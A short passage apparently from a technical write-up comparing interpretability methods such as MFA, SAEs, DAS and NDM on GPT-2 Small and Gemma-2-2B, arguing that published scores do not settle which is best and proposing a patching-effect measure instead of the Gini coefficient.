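The published scores are not enough to determine which method is best. MFA, SAEs and DAS have been tested on the same benchmark, and MFA and block-sparse featurizers on the same synthetic test, but NDM has been tested on neither. NDM and MFA have both been applied to Gemma-2-2B, though at different layers and for different tasks. GPT-2 Small offers the best opportunity for a direct comparison, because Dalili and Mahdavi trained their dictionary on activations from directly after layer 6, the same place NDM's second patching test uses.

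A fairer measure for that comparison than the Gini coefficient would be the share of the full patching effect that each method's best subspace reproduces, with the number of dimensions held equal. If only 20 of 4,096 blocks are active, the Gini coefficient is (4,096 − 20)/4,096 ≈ 0.995 even when all 20 contribute equally to the effect.
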